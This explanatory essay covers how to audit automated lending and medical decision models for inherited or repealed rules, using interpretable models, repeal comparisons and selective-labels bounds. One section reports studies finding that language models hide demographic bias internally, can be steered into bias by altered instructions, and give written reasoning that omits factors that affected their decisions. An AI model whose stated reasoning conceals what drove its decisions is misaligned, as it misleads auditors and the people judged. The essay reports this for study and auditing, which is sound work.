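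$$P(a_t = 1) = \sigma(\theta_t \cdot x_t), \qquad \theta_t = g(x_1, a_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

Here σ converts the weighted sum into a probability, and g is the neural network. A doctor can read the weights for any patient on any day.

On data from 4,195 patients, the method had an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.84 for the best uninterpretable neural network. A logistic regression that ignored the patient's history scored 0.57. Interpole, an earlier method that models decisions using a doctor's changing beliefs about the patient, scored 0.65 in a previous study.

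Whether the patient was already on antibiotics changed the weights most. If so, doctors usually continued them. Doctors were more likely to stop them if the patient had a high level of creatinine, which can be a sign of kidney damage. This fits medical practice, since antibiotics can harm the kidneys.

Deuschel and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not show how earlier events directly affect a decision. Users can see that the weights changed after a prescription, but they cannot read the neural network that changed them. A readable model can also be highly accurate without having found the right rule. Matsson and colleagues compared models of doctors' decisions on four medical datasets and found that models with similar average accuracy made different kinds of errors, at different stages of treatment.

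A missing input causes a more serious error. A readable model of the loan officers' decisions, fitted without the district, would include being a customer of a particular savings bank as part of their rule, and an auditor might conclude that the officers disliked those customers. Fitting the readable model to the scores of the bank's own model avoids this problem, because the auditor can get every input that the bank's model uses.

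### Looking inside language models

Researchers have recently tried to recover decision rules from much larger models. *J-Miner* (2026) attempts to express the decisions of fine-tuned language models as compact rules. It uses public benchmarks, so it does not test whether the approach would find a rule that a model had learned from a bank's or hospital's records.

*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) provides more direct evidence that a language model can contain information that could bias its decisions even when those decisions look fair. The models it examined made similar decisions on mortgage applications across demographic groups, but their internal calculations still contained information about the applicant's group. When the researchers reinserted this information at certain layers, almost all the decisions reversed. The effect was stronger in one direction than the other.

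In another test, a second language model repeatedly adjusted the mortgage model's instructions. The adjusted instructions produced substantial bias against applicants with names associated with Black Americans, without explicitly asking for biased decisions. A bank that audits a model under one set of instructions may therefore miss a bias that appears under another.

The researchers could not trace the information to particular components of the model. Reversing decisions by changing a model's internal calculations shows that the information can affect those decisions, but not that it normally does. The study used general-purpose models that had not been trained on one lender's files, so it does not show that the bias came from past lending decisions.

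Asking a language model to explain its decisions is not a reliable way to detect an old rule, because its written reasoning can omit factors that affected them. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes an automated search for such omitted factors. The researchers tested models on hiring, university admissions and 2,500 synthetic loan applications. They used language models to generate factors to test, and the search discarded any that appeared in the tested model's reasoning. In the hiring task, for example, ability in Spanish significantly affected at least one model's decisions, but was discarded because that model's reasoning included it. The search can find a factor that the auditor had not thought of, but the auditor would still need the decisions that the model learned from to connect that factor with an old rule.

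### Before and after a repeal

A rule change can help an auditor separate explanations that otherwise fit the same records. The auditor fits one model to staff decisions made before the change and another to those made after it, then scores the same applicants with both.

Suppose the bank forbids its officers to consider the district, and they start approving 80% of applicants everywhere. The effect of S will fall from 41 points to zero, because the district no longer matters. If the officers had been judging people by their jobs all along, S would keep its effect after the ban. Nobody could tell which explanation was right using only the records from before the ban.

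If the officers stop penalising S but the bank's automated model still does, the model is probably applying the repealed rule. The ban also gives the bank repayment data on people it used to refuse, much as Monedo's randomly approved loans did.

The test needs an accurate date for the rule change and enough staff decisions from before and after it. If a model has already replaced the staff, the later records mostly show what the model decided. Published uses of this test on a trained model are hard to find, although some institutions have suitable records. Earnest, for instance, dropped its college default-rate variable and its green-card rule on known dates.

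Staff may keep applying part of a rule after its repeal. If the officers kept half of their old penalty and approved 50% of applicants in D, the effect of S would fall only to about 21 points. The applicants may change too, because people who expected a refusal might start to apply. Other events, such as a rise in interest rates, could alter lending at the same time.

Comparing the bank with a similar one that never had the rule can help with such events. If the effect of S fell by 41 points at the first bank and by 10 at the other, the repeal would account for about 31 of the 41 points. This assumes that, without the repeal, the effect would have changed by the same amount at both banks.

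### What the data cannot settle

Without a repeal or random lending, the loan records are consistent with a wide range of repayment rates. The officers approved 104 of the 310 people with S, and about 94 of them repaid. If the bank had lent to all 310, the repayment rate could have been anywhere from 30% to 97%, depending on how many of the 206 people it refused would have repaid. The same calculation for people without S gives 67% to 93%. People with S could therefore be anywhere from 62 points less likely to repay than people without S to 29 points more likely.

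An auditor can sometimes prove that a different algorithm would be better, even when outcomes are missing. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* compares algorithms on their error rates in two groups and on the gap between the groups' approval rates. An algorithm is on the *frontier* if no other can improve one of these three figures without making another worse. The paper examines whether the records are enough to show that the current algorithm is not on the frontier.

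There are countless ways to fill in the missing outcomes, but the auditor needs to check only the one that most favours the current algorithm. This means assuming that everyone with a missing outcome whom the algorithm would approve would have repaid, and that everyone it would refuse would have defaulted. If an alternative makes fewer errors even then, it makes fewer errors however the missing outcomes would have turned out. The largest improvement that an auditor can guarantee for both groups is

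$$J^{*} = \max_{a}\; \min_{\lambda}\; \min_{g}\, \big[\text{error}_g(\text{current}; \lambda) - \text{error}_g(a; \lambda)\big]$$

where λ is a way of filling in the missing outcomes, g is a group, and a is any algorithm with no wider gap in approval rates than the current one. If J\* is above zero, a single alternative lowers each group's error rate by at least that amount. If it is zero, the current algorithm may be on the frontier, and the records cannot rule this out.

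For example, suppose the current algorithm would refuse 100 people with the same features. Officers had approved 70 of them, and 60 of those repaid. Refusing everyone is therefore wrong in at least 60 cases. Approving everyone is wrong in at most 40 cases: the 10 who defaulted and the 30 whom officers refused, whose outcomes are unknown. Approving everyone therefore makes at least 20 fewer errors. If officers had approved only 30 people and 27 had repaid, refusing everyone could be wrong in as few as 27 cases and approving everyone in as many as 73. The records would then be insufficient to determine which choice makes fewer errors.

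Approving everyone in a group is certain to be better than refusing them all only if more than half of the whole group is known to have repaid. Among people with S, 30% are known to have repaid, so the bank cannot prove from its records that its model is wrong to refuse them, even though 90% of those who got loans repaid.

The paper's result requires both known repayments and known defaults among every kind of applicant, so it does not cover people whom a bank has always refused. The October 2026 draft does not yet apply the method to real data.

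Complete outcomes would show how well people with S repay, but not why the officers refused anyone. Suppose the bank approved applicants at random and found that 63% of people with S repaid, compared with 80% of the others. A model trained on these results would penalise S whether or not any officer had counted the district against applicants. The officers might have noticed that residents of D defaulted more often and used the district as a shortcut, or they might have been prejudiced against people who also happened to be riskier. Earlier decisions could even have caused the difference in repayment, as they apparently caused the low death rate among pneumonia patients with asthma. To learn the officers' reasons, an auditor would need other evidence, such as written instructions, notes on the files or interviews with the officers.
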